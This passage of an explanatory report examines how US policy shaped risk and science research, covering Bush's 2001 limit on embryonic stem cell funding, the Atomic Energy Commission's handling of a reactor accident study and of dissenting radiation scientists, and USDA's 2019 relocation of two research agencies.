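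The government has also considered limiting the access-to-information law. Beeby (2025), in *Ottawa planning to make access to information even more restrictive*, reported that an internal briefing for the responsible minister described possible changes that could restrict what the public can obtain. Journalists and campaigners used that law to obtain the emails about Tarasick, Spears and Bothwell. Without it, they would have known that the interviews never took place or came too late, but not who had stopped them.

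## Limits on US funding for embryonic stem cell research

In August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research to existing cell lines. He objected to destroying embryos, not to anything the research might find, and states, companies and charities could still pay for work that the federal government would not. American research fell behind at first but had largely caught up by 2007, two years before President Barack Obama lifted the limit.

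### Embryonic stem cells and the moral objection

Most cells in the body are specialised for one job, as heart muscle cells are for contracting. A stem cell is not yet specialised, and can either copy itself or produce specialised cells. Stem cells from adult tissue produce only a few types of cell, but embryonic stem cells can produce any of the more than 200 types in the body. Researchers hoped to use them to study early human development and to grow replacements for tissue that diseases such as diabetes destroy.

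In 1998 James Thomson, a biologist at the University of Wisconsin, and colleagues became the first to isolate embryonic stem cells from human embryos. They used embryos a few days old that couples had donated after fertility treatment. Removing the cells destroys the embryo. The cells keep dividing in a dish, and biologists call the descendants of one embryo's cells a line. One line can supply many laboratories for years.

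Opponents of embryonic stem cell research hold that a human life with full moral worth begins at fertilisation, so destroying an embryo is wrong however useful the results. Supporters reply that an embryo at the stage used for research has no nervous system, and that clinics would discard many of the spare embryos anyway. Opponents answer that it is wrong to kill a person for research even if that person will soon die. The two sides largely agree about the biology, so experiments cannot settle the dispute.

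The Dickey-Wicker Amendment, a rider that Congress first attached to the spending law for 1996, forbids federal funding for research that creates or destroys human embryos. Thomson had relied instead on money from Geron, a biotechnology company. Jay Dickey, one of the rider's sponsors, also led the effort to cut the CDC's money for gun research in 1996. In 1999 the health department's chief lawyer, Harriet Rabb, concluded that the rider did not cover work on cells that someone else had extracted without federal money, because the cells themselves are not embryos. The NIH invited grant applications on that basis in August 2000, but the Bush administration put the applications on hold before the agency had awarded any grants.

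### The August 2001 rule

Bush's rule allowed federal grants for research on embryonic stem cell lines that existed on 9 August 2001, and barred them for making or studying newer ones. Bush reasoned that the embryos used to create the existing lines were already dead, so funding research on those lines would not encourage anyone to destroy more. The compromise displeased opponents of embryo research, who objected to any federal support for it, and many scientists, who had expected fewer conditions.

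The rule released the first federal grants for this research, so it was more generous than any earlier policy, but it was a restriction compared with what scientists had expected before the 2000 election.

Bush said that more than 60 lines already existed, but only about 21 ever became available to federally funded researchers. Some of the others had failed to grow, and some remained with laboratories that did not distribute them. Most of the available lines were also poor candidates for treating patients. Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, cite a 2005 finding that human cells grown on mouse tissue had taken up a foreign molecule that a patient's immune system might attack. The available lines remained useful for basic research, but a scientist who wanted cells with the mutation for a particular inherited disease generally needed a new line.

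A scientist could study new lines with private money and old ones with a federal grant, but had to do so in physically and organisationally separate laboratories, so that no microscope or technician paid for by the grant supported the barred work. The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads* reported that the need to raise private money and set up a second laboratory with its own staff, equipment and supplies was discouraging researchers. One was Fred Gage of the Salk Institute in San Diego, who studied how embryonic stem cells become brain cells. He said, "I would say that I'm limiting my effort in this field."

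### Measuring the American shortfall

Furman and colleagues asked how much the rule had reduced American scientists' work building on the early stem cell discoveries. They compared 16 founding papers on human embryonic stem cells, taken from a list the NIH had compiled in June 2001, with 51 founding papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off individual genes. Both fields took off in the United States in 1998, and biologists considered them about equally important, but no rule restricted research on RNA interference.

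For each year from 1996 to 2007, they then counted the papers that cited each founding paper and sorted them by whether the corresponding author worked in the United States or abroad. This difference-in-differences design, with foreign scientists as a second comparison, measures how far American stem cell research lagged behind foreign research in the field, after adjusting for the gap between American and foreign scientists in RNA interference research.

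American output can grow and still show a shortfall on this measure. Suppose that American and foreign laboratories each publish 50 papers a year on stem cells and 50 on RNA interference. A few years later, each group publishes 200 a year on RNA interference, and foreign laboratories also publish 200 on stem cells. The expected American number for stem cells is then 200. If American laboratories publish only 80, the shortfall is 60%, even though their stem cell output has grown by more than half.

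The table gives the yearly estimates. The last column shows whether chance alone could plausibly explain the gap, by the usual 5% standard.

| Year | American stem cell research compared with the expected level | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | −15% | No |
| 1999 | −36% | No |
| 2000 | −11% | No |
| 2001 | −51% | Yes |
| 2002 | −58% | Yes |
| 2003 | −60% | Yes |
| 2004 | −33% | Yes |
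| 2005 | −26% | Yes |
| 2006 | −34% | Yes |
| 2007 | −21% | No |

The average shortfall in American output was 59% in 2002–2003 and 29% in 2004–2007. Furman and colleagues describe American output in 2007 as statistically indistinguishable from the foreign level. This does not establish a full recovery, because the margin of error for that year runs from a shortfall of nearly half to a surplus of about 20%.

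After 2003, research recovered almost completely at the 25 highest-ranked American research universities but only partly at other American institutions. Over the whole period after the rule, the shortfall averaged about 33% at the top universities and 46% at the others. The shortfall was largest for papers with only American authors. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues dropped in 2001 but showed no shortfall after that.

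### What the estimates assume

The main assumption is that, without the rule, the American position in stem cell research would have followed that in RNA interference. The years before the rule give some reason to doubt this, because American stem cell research was already below the expected level in 1998, 1999 and 2000, though none of those gaps is significant by itself. Measured against the average of those three years, the shortfall in 2003 would be about 50% instead of 60%, and it would have disappeared by 2007.

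The estimated shortfall also depends on the comparison field. For 2002–2003, Furman and colleagues found a shortfall of 46% when they used papers that had appeared next to the stem cell papers in the same journals, and 36% when they used research on adult and animal stem cells. They trust the 36% figure least because scientists could easily move between the two kinds of stem cell research. Such moves would have enlarged the comparison field in the United States and exaggerated the shortfall, yet this comparison gives the smallest one. Many laboratories worked with several kinds of stem cell, so the rule may have slowed the comparison field too.

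The design also depends on the rule having come as a surprise, and there is good evidence that it did, since even its supporters had not known what Bush would decide. But the gap opened too early for the rule to explain all of it. Papers in this field took roughly six months to a year to appear, so the rule can't have had much effect on those published in 2001. Uncertainty after the election and the hold on grant applications are more likely causes of that year's gap.

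Finally, the method assumes that scientists who built on the founding papers were as likely to cite them after the rule as before. If American scientists had stopped citing these papers to avoid attention, as some sexuality researchers removed revealing words from their grant applications, the study would have counted hidden research as lost. That seems unlikely, because using an approved line was legal and a paper normally has to cite the source of its cells. The method also misses any research that started from entirely new ideas and cited none of the founding papers.

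*Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) reached the more reassuring conclusion that, after an early lag, the rule had no significant effect on the total amount of American research. American scientists had a 34% share of the 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells that the study counted from 1999 to 2010. Their share was also 34% in RNA interference and 29% in other stem cell research over about the same years.

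The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both sets of data are consistent with a loss that was large for about three years and small by the end of the decade. The field produced only 42 papers in its first five years, so even a severe early shortfall hardly changes the decade's total. Vakili and colleagues also accept an earlier finding that American work on deriving new lines declined. Deriving new lines was the activity the rule most directly targeted, but it accounted for less than a tenth of publications.

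### State, private and foreign money

In November 2004 California's voters approved $3 billion in bonds for stem cell research over ten years and created a state agency, the California Institute for Regenerative Medicine, to award the money. This came to about $300 million a year for embryonic and other stem cells, while the federal government spent about $24 million on human embryonic stem cells in 2005. Connecticut, Illinois, Massachusetts and New Jersey soon began similar programmes, and Maryland and New York followed in 2007 and 2008.

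State money cannot have started the rebound, which was under way in 2004. No state funded research projects until New Jersey did in December 2005. Lawsuits kept California from selling its bonds until 2007, and in that year only a small part of the money states had approved had reached laboratories.

Private money arrived sooner. Harvard University set up a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. Several other universities and medical centres, including Stanford, Johns Hopkins and Cornell, received pledges of more than $10 million each. No one has exact totals, but Furman and colleagues judge that private funding roughly matched public funding in the years after the rule. The first federal grants for the approved lines may also have begun to produce papers by 2004, in which case part of the rebound came from federal money that the rule allowed.

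Other scientists found partners abroad. Britain, Israel, Singapore and Sweden allowed researchers to derive new lines. Almost 30% of American papers on human embryonic stem cells had a foreign co-author, according to Vakili and colleagues. From 2002 to 2010, Americans in this field worked with colleagues in permissive countries 3.9 times as often as with colleagues in restrictive ones. The ratio was 1.5 in RNA interference and other stem cell research, so the permissive laws probably attracted the Americans. Researchers and officials in China, India and Brazil told an interviewer that American reluctance gave their countries a chance to compete.

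These substitutes left out scientists who had neither rich donors nor a supportive state government. Publications rose at similar rates in all groups of states until about 2007, then climbed steeply in the states that had funded the research early and fell in those that never did. California eventually produced 30% of American publications. Some of the fall in other states may reflect scientists moving to California or Massachusetts, which would be a loss to their old universities but not to the country. Louisiana withheld money and also banned the destruction of embryos for any purpose.

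### Why the damage was smaller than in other cases

Countries with stricter laws show what might have happened if Bush had tried to stop the research altogether. Vakili and colleagues classed ten countries as restrictive, including Germany, Italy and Japan. Scientists in those countries wrote 28% of papers on other kinds of stem cell from 1999 to 2010 but only 11% of those on human embryonic stem cells. The American share was slightly higher for embryonic cells than for the others. The comparison is rough, because the study classed each country only once for the whole period and people in restrictive countries may have had less interest in the work. But the gap is so wide that the legal freedom to use non-federal money probably explains much of the American recovery.

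Stem cell scientists waited about three years for alternative funding, whereas American gun researchers waited at least 17 years for their largest private grants and Soviet geneticists had no second funder. Stem cell research offered the prospect of cures and commercial products, so it attracted support from patients' groups, companies and voters that research on gun deaths could not.

The rule was also clearer than the Dickey Amendment, which banned promoting gun control without defining what that meant. Federal funding was limited to stem cell lines that existed on 9 August 2001, and the NIH published a list of those that qualified. Scientists who disagreed with Bush's ethics could still tell which lines they could study with federal money. They were also free to publish and discuss their findings.

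### The 2009 reversal and the 2010 injunction

On 9 March 2009 Obama issued an order that allowed the NIH to support research on newer lines as well. The agency's ethical guidelines required the lines to come from spare fertility treatment embryos that couples had donated with informed consent. It approved the first lines under these guidelines that December. The Dickey-Wicker Amendment remained in force, so scientists still could not use federal money to derive the lines.

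Two scientists who worked with adult stem cells, James Sherley and Theresa Deisher, sued, arguing that the rider barred federal funding for all research that depended on destroying embryos, whoever had destroyed them. On 23 August 2010 a federal judge, Royce Lamberth, found that they were likely to win and issued a preliminary injunction against the funding. His reading was stricter than Bush's rule because it would also have cut off funding for the old lines. The NIH told its own scientists to stop their experiments.

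An appeals court suspended the injunction after 17 days and overturned it in April 2011, but the case did not end until January 2013, when the Supreme Court declined to hear it. For more than two years, a scientist could hold a valid federal grant without knowing whether a court would cancel it. A laboratory that stops feeding a cell culture for a few weeks loses it.

Aaron Levine, a public policy scholar at Georgia Tech, surveyed American stem cell scientists while the case was still before the courts. Many, including some who did not use embryonic cells, said the uncertainty had disrupted or delayed their work. The survey relied on the scientists' own accounts, and those upset by the case had more reason to respond. It shows that a short legal interruption could unsettle plans well beyond the grants at stake, but it did not measure how much research the country lost.

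### NIH policy in 2026

On 23 January 2026 the NIH stopped reviewing applications to add new lines to its list of approved embryonic stem cell lines while it considered whether scientists still needed embryonic cells. The NIH (2026) notice allows research to continue on the 503 lines already approved, more than 200 of which carry mutations linked to disease. According to the notice, the agency had approved no new line since December 2023, and its spending on embryonic stem cells had levelled off since 2019. Spending on induced pluripotent stem cells, which scientists make by reprogramming adult cells to behave like embryonic ones, was still rising.

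Bush defended his limit on moral grounds, whereas officials in 2026 gave mostly scientific reasons. In the NIH (2026) press release, the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., spoke of a duty to "move beyond practices becoming obsolete". But ethics also played some part in the decision. The same month, the NIH ended its support for research using human fetal tissue, partly to reduce "ethical concerns", and said in the same statement that it would review embryonic stem cells next.

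The NIH accepted public comments until 24 April. The ISSCR, an international society of nearly 5,000 stem cell scientists, clinicians and others, argued that the research still needed federal investment. Randolph (2026) reported in *FASEB Comments on NIH RFI on hESC Utility* that FASEB, a federation of American biology societies, had asked the agency to lift the pause. In its *Public Comment* (2026), the Charlotte Lozier Institute, which opposes abortion, urged the agency to prohibit further funding.

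In June 2026 the NIH website still listed the pause. Like the 2001 rule, the pause limits federal funding to existing lines, but scientists now have more than 20 times as many to choose from, and few had been asking for new ones. The pause alone will therefore probably do little harm. Ending funding for work on the approved lines would be more restrictive than Bush's rule.

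## Radiation risk research inside the US Atomic Energy Commission

From 1947 to 1975 one federal agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), made America's nuclear weapons, promoted nuclear power and funded research on the dangers of both. No law barred that research, and the government spent heavily on it. But the AEC withheld an unwelcome study of reactor accidents, and one of its laboratories took away most of the staff of a scientist who had publicly disputed the AEC's radiation limits. In 1977 the AEC's successor ended a researcher's contract to study cancer in nuclear workers, though auditors found that officials had been unhappy with his work for years.

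### One agency with two duties

Congress created the AEC in 1946 mainly to build weapons. In 1954, Congress opened nuclear technology to private companies and told the AEC to both promote and regulate the new industry. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the only congressional committee that oversaw the agency, also wanted nuclear power to grow.

In the 1950s, the AEC's safety advisers raised concerns about Fermi 1, a reactor planned for Michigan. The AEC withheld their report from the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy and Michigan's governor, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025). The AEC's chairman attended the groundbreaking while the reactor's application was still under review.

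*Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992) is the fullest account of what followed. J. Samuel Walker was the historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which inherited the AEC's regulatory work. He had full access to the records and criticises both the AEC and its opponents.

### The reactor accident study

In 1957 Congress was deciding whether the government should help insure nuclear plants. Private insurers would cover only $60 million per accident. The AEC asked Brookhaven National Laboratory, which it funded, how bad an accident could be. The resulting report, WASH-740, estimated that the worst case could kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion in property damage. It included a guess that the yearly chance of a major accident at any one reactor was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Congress then passed the Price-Anderson Act, which added $500 million of government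 cover for plants licensed in the next ten years.

In 1964, with the law due for renewal, Representative Chet Holifield of the Joint Committee asked the AEC to update the study. Some officials expected more reassuring results because engineers had learned a great deal about reactors since 1957, but reactors had also become larger. The new study assumed a plant at least five times as powerful as the one in the original study. It considered an accident in which the core melted, every safety system failed and a large hole opened in the containment building. Radioactive material could contaminate an area the size of Pennsylvania and cause $17 billion in damage. One estimate put deaths at 45,000, but the Brookhaven team decided to leave casualties out of its report.

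Engineers had reasonable objections. William Cottrell, who coordinated safety research at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, complained that the team had ignored experiments suggesting that a damaged reactor would release less radioactive material. Kenneth Downes, who led the Brookhaven work, replied that he knew of no data that would substantially lower the damage estimate. His team also declined to estimate how likely such an accident was, so its estimated death toll was of little use for judging the risk.

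The AEC asked another contractor, the Planning Research Corporation, for the probability. From 1,500 reactor-years of operation, the firm could be 95% confident only that the chance of a catastrophe was no more than one in 500 per reactor per year. The arithmetic shows why it could not do better. If the true chance were one in 500, the probability of getting through 1,500 reactor-years without a catastrophe would be

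(499/500)^1500 ≈ 0.05

so a clean record of that length could not rule out anything lower. The firm's experts believed the real chance was much smaller, but a country with 100 reactors and a one-in-500 risk would expect a catastrophe every five years.

If the AEC published the worst case from its study, it would help opponents of nuclear power, including the coal industry. But if the study assumed that the safety systems worked, the estimated damage outside the plant would be so small that the industry would hardly need government insurance. According to Walker, industry representatives urged the AEC to keep the results from the public. One commissioner, John Palfrey, argued for publication, pointing out that the AEC was calling the risk "small enough to impose on large populations, but not small enough" for reactor companies to bear.

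Palfrey lost the argument. In June 1965 the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, told the Joint Committee in a two-page letter that a major accident was less likely than the 1957 study had suggested but that its consequences could be "substantially more". Another commissioner persuaded a trade journal not to write about the new study. When an anti-nuclear campaigner asked for a copy, Palfrey himself replied that "no new report is in existence or contemplated". The drafts stayed out of public view until 1973. The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* attributes the figure of 45,000 deaths to an "updated 1965 issue" of the report, but the AEC never issued an update.

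Walker concludes that engineers lost no vital insight, because the update had too little data to improve much on the first study. But decision-makers did lose useful information. When Congress renewed the insurance law in 1965, it kept total cover at $560 million, about 3% of the damage in the new worst case. Seaborg's letter had not given members a damage estimate to compare with that sum.

### Gofman and Tamplin's cancer estimates

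In 1963 the AEC set up a biomedical programme at its Livermore laboratory in California to study fallout from nuclear tests. John Gofman, a chemist and physician, ran it. In 1969 the physicist Ernest Sternglass claimed that fallout had killed 375,000 infants. Arthur Tamplin, one of Gofman's group leaders, examined the claim and found that Sternglass had exaggerated the effect at least a hundredfold. But Tamplin calculated that fallout might still have caused as many as 4,000 infant and 8,000 fetal deaths.

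John Totter, who directed the AEC's biology and medicine division, welcomed the criticism of Sternglass but considered Tamplin's own numbers unproven. He suggested that Tamplin publish them separately in a peer-reviewed technical journal. Tamplin refused. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* printed his article in December 1969, and the AEC did not try to stop its publication.

By then Gofman and Tamplin had turned to nuclear power. Federal guidelines allowed the population an average dose of 0.17 rads a year from such sources. (A rad is a unit of absorbed radiation equal to 0.01 gray, the modern unit.) In *Low dose radiation and cancer*, a paper they delivered in October 1969, they argued for a limit one-tenth as high. They calculated that if everyone in the country received the full permitted dose, 17,000 more people would develop cancer each year. They later raised the figure to 32,000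 and called for a limit of zero.

Gofman and Tamplin had extrapolated from people exposed to high doses, assuming that harm is proportional to dose. On that assumption, if 100 rads each caused 50 extra cancers among 1,000 people, 0.1 rad each would cause 50 among a million. AEC scientists objected that radiation received slowly, over years, probably does less damage than the same amount received at once. They also noted that Gofman and Tamplin had no new data and had only reinterpreted what other experts had already considered.

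The larger disagreement was about exposure. The limits applied at a plant's boundary, so the population as a whole could not receive anything close to the permitted dose. Theos Thompson, an AEC commissioner, estimated that all the reactors running, under construction or planned would cause less than one extra case of cancer or leukaemia a year. He based this on what plants would release, whereas Gofman and Tamplin based their estimate of 17,000 cases on the dose the guidelines allowed. It was fair to ask why the government permitted a dose it considered unthinkable in practice. But many people took the 17,000 cases as a forecast, and the two scientists did little to correct them.

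In *The Gofman-Tamplin Cancer Risk Controversy*, Calabrese credits Gofman's Senate testimony with leading to an independent review by the National Academy of Sciences. In 1972 the reviewers estimated that exposing everyone to the permitted dose would cause between 3,000 and 15,000 cancer deaths a year, most likely about 6,000. Gofman and Tamplin had counted cancer cases, including nonfatal ones, so their first estimate was only moderately high, though their later one was harder to defend.

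### Tamplin's lost staff

The AEC's commissioners discussed requiring Gofman and Tamplin to clear their public statements in advance, but decided against it. But Roger Batzel, a manager at Livermore, pressed Tamplin to change a paper for a scientific conference in December 1969. Gofman and Tamplin later said that Batzel had left little in it "but the prepositions and conjunctions". Walker calls that an exaggeration, because the paper Tamplin delivered forcefully repeated his earlier arguments, but he considers Batzel's interference indefensible.

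In July 1970 the *Washington Post* reported that Tamplin had lost 11 of his 12 staff. Gofman had lost two of 12, but he did not see this as punishment because other offices had faced similar cuts. Livermore replied that its whole budget had shrunk, that seven of Tamplin's people had moved by mutual agreement and that the work of three others no longer deserved support. The AEC added that Tamplin's work on radiation standards relied on published literature and did not need a large staff.

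Walker found no record of a formal decision to punish Tamplin, but he concludes that the transfers were retaliation. They were far out of proportion to cuts elsewhere, and the AEC barely tried to explain why the group's work had suddenly lost its value. The AEC had also written a paper weighing "definitive action" against the two men. Seaborg opposed firing them, saying the AEC should answer them in open debate.

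*John Gofman's Nuclear Courage*, a sympathetic article in The Nation, dates the staff losses to 1972, but the *Post* had reported them two years earlier. According to the article, the AEC later threatened to withdraw Gofman's $250,000 for cancer research, the National Cancer Institute rejected his request for replacement funds, and he then left Livermore. The article calls this a blacklist, but the institute rejects many applications, so one rejection does not establish its motive.

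The dispute also contributed to stricter rules. AEC regulators had privately proposed tighter limits before Gofman and Tamplin spoke out, but the Joint Committee had blocked those limits. In June 1971 the AEC overrode the committee's objections and proposed that companies design plants so that a person at the boundary would receive no more than about 5 millirem a year, 1% of the legal limit for an individual. Gofman and Tamplin had originally asked for a tenfold cut. Walker thinks the AEC would probably have given way to the committee again without the public criticism.

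### The Hanford worker study

In 1964 the AEC hired Thomas Mancuso of the University of Pittsburgh to study the health of workers at several of its plants, including Hanford, in Washington State, which made plutonium for bombs. In 1974 a state researcher reported an excess of cancers among Hanford workers. According to Mancuso, officials wanted him to publish his preliminary findings to refute that report, and they ended his contract when he refused. The officials said he had produced no publishable results in all that time.

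Congress's auditors, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), investigated. GAO's *Review of the Department of Energy's Controversial Termination of a Research Contract* (1979) found that officials had been dissatisfied with Mancuso and had seriously considered replacing him years before the state's findings appeared. GAO criticised them for not acting sooner. Their earlier dissatisfaction undermines the claim that they removed Mancuso only because he refused to help them, although a long-standing complaint can also be a pretext for dismissal. GAO did not think the three contractors who took over were necessarily bad choices, but it warned of an "image problem" when contractors that develop nuclear power also study its safety.

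Mancuso continued his research with other money, including some of his retirement savings, according to Cold War Patriots, a group that supports former nuclear workers. In 1977, Mancuso, the British epidemiologist Alice Stewart and the statistician George Kneale published an analysis that linked low radiation doses at Hanford to cancer. They had compared the recorded doses of workers who died of cancer with those of workers who died of other causes.

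Other statisticians criticised this method. A worker's total dose grows over a career, and cancer's share of deaths changes with age and from one decade to the next. The two can therefore rise together even if radiation has no effect. When critics reanalysed the records and allowed for age and year of death, the link remained mainly in two less common cancers, of the pancreas and the bone marrow. Later studies of far more workers found that cancer deaths rise with dose, but much less steeply than the 1977 paper estimated.

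### Separating research from promotion

By 1974 both supporters and critics of nuclear power wanted separate agencies to promote and regulate it. On 11 October that year, President Gerald Ford signed the law that broke up the AEC. According to the official history *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Energy Research and Development Administration replaced the AEC in January 1975. The latter became part of the new Department of Energy in October 1977.

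The law moved reactor licensing out of the agency that promoted reactors but left the worker health studies there. The agency that ended Mancuso's contract was therefore still responsible for nuclear development and for the plants where the workers had received their doses. The Energy Department did not transfer these studies to the health department's National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health until around 1990. It continued to pay for them, so the separation was incomplete. A similar question about independence arises today over the federal government's AI testing centre, which belongs to the Commerce Department.

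Laboratory research on low doses of radiation stayed with the Energy Department. According to Atomic Insights, a pro-nuclear blog, the department gradually withdrew the funding between 2009 and 2011 and spent it on biofuels. This was probably an ordinary choice between priorities, but it shows that risk research can lose funding in a department with other goals even when nobody objects to the findings.

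### Why firmer estimates took decades

The best evidence on low doses now comes from INWORKS, which pools the records of nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States. *How Does Environmental and Occupational Exposure Contribute to Carcinogenesis* gives the project's earlier result for solid cancers (all cancers except those of the blood and similar tissues). *Radiation-related occupational cancer and its recognition criteria in South Korea* explains that the result of an older 15-country study was no longer statistically significant without the Canadian workers, whose dose records were doubtful. *Cancer mortality and incidence following external occupational radiation exposure* (Haylock, Gillies and colleagues, 2018) analysed only Britain's national registry.

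| Study | Workers | Increase in cancer death rate per gray | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 countries | 407,391 | 97% | 27% to 180% |
| INWORKS, earlier result | 308,297 | 47% | 18% to 79% |
| British registry, 2018 | 167,003 | 28% | 6% to 53% |
| INWORKS, 2023 | 309,932 | 52% | 27% to 77% |

The studies cover slightly different sets of cancers, and the first margin is a 95% interval while the others are 90% intervals. The British result is per sievert, which is equivalent to a gray for the radiation these workers mostly received.

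Few workers receive close to one gray. If the average career dose is 0.02 gray, or 2 rads, an increase of 52% per gray would raise cancer deaths by about 1%. In a workforce with 1,000 cancer deaths, radiation would account for about ten, while chance alone could move the total by about 60 in either direction. Comparing workers with high and low doses makes the effect easier to detect, but researchers still need tens of thousands of deaths. INWORKS had about 28,000 from solid cancers by 2023. No one could have produced an estimate this firm in 1977, because most workers who started at Hanford in the 1940s and 1950s were still alive when Mancuso lost his contract.

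Britain offers a rough comparison, because public health agencies have run its registry in recent decades. Ganesh (2009), in *News and Events*, describes the registry's 2009 results, then the most precise available, as continuing a study begun in 1976. Haylock and colleagues report that ten more years of follow-up then narrowed the margin of error further. The American work was not late by comparison. The British study's first analysis appeared in 1992, 16 years after the study began, and the contractors who replaced Mancuso in the United States published an analysis of Hanford deaths in 1979, 15 years after that study began.

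Ending Mancuso's contract therefore probably caused little of the delay. The study continued, and its records later became part of INWORKS. If officials had replaced Mancuso when they first became dissatisfied, as GAO thought they should have, the first results might have come a few years earlier. The damage to trust lasted longer, because until about 1990 the department that had exposed the workers also decided who could study their records. People who doubted its reassuring results had no independent analysis of the full data to check them against.

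The pooled studies have not settled the whole dispute between Gofman and the AEC. *Updated Mortality Analysis of SELTINE, the French Cohort of Nuclear Workers, 1968–2014* describes radiation's effects on cancer as well established above 0.1 gray, but notes that questions remain about how risk changes with dose below that level, where most nuclear workers' exposures fall.

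## The closure and relocation of US government research offices

In 2019 the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) moved two research agencies from Washington to Kansas City, about 1,000 miles away, and more than half of their staff left. In 1995 Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised it on science and technology since 1972. Both decisions broke up groups of experts, though neither barred research on any subject. The relocated agencies returned to their earlier staff numbers within three years, but their workforce was less experienced than before. Congress took 24 years to set up a permanent team that does part of the closed office's work.

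### The reasons for the 2019 move

The Economic Research Service (ERS) studies farm markets, trade, food safety and the rural economy. The National Institute of Food and Agriculture (NIFA) awards about $2 billion a year in grants to states, universities and other institutions. In August 2018 the agriculture secretary, Sonny Perdue, announced that both agencies would leave Washington. He said the move would help them attract staff trained in agriculture, bring them closer to the people they served, and save money on pay and rent. In June 2019 he chose Kansas City, and employees had until 30 September to move or leave their jobs.

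The department expected to save more than $300 million over 15 years. *Evidence-Based Policy Making* (2022), a report by Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office, found that the decision was not fully consistent with an evidence-based approach. The department's analysis had assumed that nobody would resign, so it left out the cost of replacing staff.

The other two reasons are also doubtful. Much of the agencies' work involves advising Congress, which is in Washington. Officials later said that letting people work remotely had helped recruitment. Between August 2021 and May 2022, NIFA hired 71 people into permanently remote posts that did not require them to live in Kansas City.

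Critics suspected a political motive. ERS economists had produced findings that did not suit the administration, including that its tax cuts would benefit farmers unevenly. The original plan would also have put ERS under the department's chief economist, who reports to the secretary's office, but the department later dropped that part. Mick Mulvaney, President Donald Trump's acting chief of staff at the time, joked that moving the jobs was "a wonderful way to streamline government", according to KSTP's *USDA relocations curtail ag research, farmer confidence*.

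Mulvaney's joke suggests that the White House welcomed the resignations, but not that it wanted to suppress a finding. NIFA also moved, although its main job is to award grants rather than publish economic analysis. The move also followed a wider presidential initiative to take agency headquarters out of Washington. A wish to shrink the government therefore explains the choice of these two agencies better than hostility to ERS's research, although both may have played a part.

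### Fewer reports and late grants

GAO's *Agency Relocations* (2022) estimates that the two agencies lost 278 permanent full-time employees in the year to September 2019, having started it with 561. More left over the following months, and by July 2020 each agency had only about 150. 680 KFEQ's *Focus switched on USDA moves* (2019) reports that 214 of the 329 posts ERS had money for were vacant in October 2019. The CDC's injury centre also had a budget but too few people to use it after the layoffs of 2025.

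ERS published fewer research reports and journal articles in 2019 and 2020. *Moving USDA research units from D.C. to K.C. made them less productive* (2023) reports that the number of articles fell by more than half. The number of outlook reports, which forecast supply and demand for specific crops and other farm products, held steady because the law requires them and managers gave them priority. The staff shortage therefore reduced the number of longer studies, which can take two years and are not legally required.

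At NIFA, the median time to process and fund a competitive grant rose from 205 days to 235. By the end of March 2020, the agency had funded 53% of the previous year's competitive grants, compared with 65% at the same point a year earlier and 75% to 94% in the three years before that. Grants were already slowing before most of the staff left, so the move does not account for the whole delay.

NIFA also gives universities regular grants under formulas set by law. It lost seven of its eight budget staff in the year to September 2019, and by the end of March it had made no payments on any of the 454 formula grants for 2020. It had made payments on nearly all of them by the end of May, a delay of about two months. The delay could have held up a season's fieldwork at some universities, but GAO did not study how it affected recipients' research.

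GAO had no comparison agency, and the COVID-19 pandemic began six months after the move. The pandemic cannot have caused the resignations or the grant delays that already existed in March 2020, but it may have affected the number of reports that year.

### Headcount and experience

The table shows the number of permanent full-time staff at the end of each September and the share who had worked at the agencies for more than two years. The percentages come from GAO's staff counts.

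| Year | ERS staff | ERS staff with over two years' service | NIFA staff | NIFA staff with over two years' service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 273 | 84% | 288 | 82% |
| 2019 | 210 | 84% | 197 | 84% |
| 2020 | 193 | 46% | 183 | 31% |
| 2021 | 246 | 34% | 246 | 21% |

By June 2022 ERS had 285 permanent staff and NIFA had 323, so both had passed their 2018 levels less than three years after the move. The number of economists at ERS fell from 165 in 2018 to 129 in 2020 but recovered sooner than total staff, reaching 168 in 2021. But 2018 is a low baseline, because both agencies had been shrinking for several years. ERS had employed 317 people in 2015.

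Few of the people in those posts had worked at the agencies in September 2018. Three years later, only 83 ERS employees had more than two years' service, so at most 30% of the 2018 staff remained. At NIFA the maximum was 51 people, or 18%. Some of the others would have left anyway, but at the departure rate of the year to September 2018, about 190 of ERS's 273 employees and 214 of NIFA's 288 would have stayed. ERS probably kept more of its staff because the department let 76 ERS posts remain in Washington, compared with 21 at NIFA.

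The staff losses also cut the share of Black employees by more than half at both agencies. Their numbers fell from 134 to 47 at NIFA and from 60 to 21 at ERS.

Hiring can restore headcount quickly, but it initially lowers average experience. Between September 2020 and September 2021, ERS grew by 27%, while the share of staff with more than two years' service fell from 46% to 34%. GAO's two-year threshold also makes the recovery look faster than it is. If everyone hired in 2020 and 2021 had stayed, nearly all staff would have passed the threshold by late 2023. But an economist hired in 2020 to replace one who left in 2019 after 20 years at ERS would not match that length of service until 2040.

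Length of service at one agency is an imperfect measure of expertise, since a recruit may have studied farm markets for years elsewhere. But such a recruit lacks tacit knowledge of the agency's own data and of which past forecasts failed and why.

Some work does not seem to need long experience. NIFA, with a mostly new workforce, processed the next round of competitive grants faster than in any of the previous five years. However, GAO had no measure of whether the new staff ran the competitions as well or chose equally good research questions. KSTP reported that some farmers had less confidence in the agencies' work after the move, but its report relied on a few people's opinions, not a test of quality.

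### The 2025–26 relocation plan

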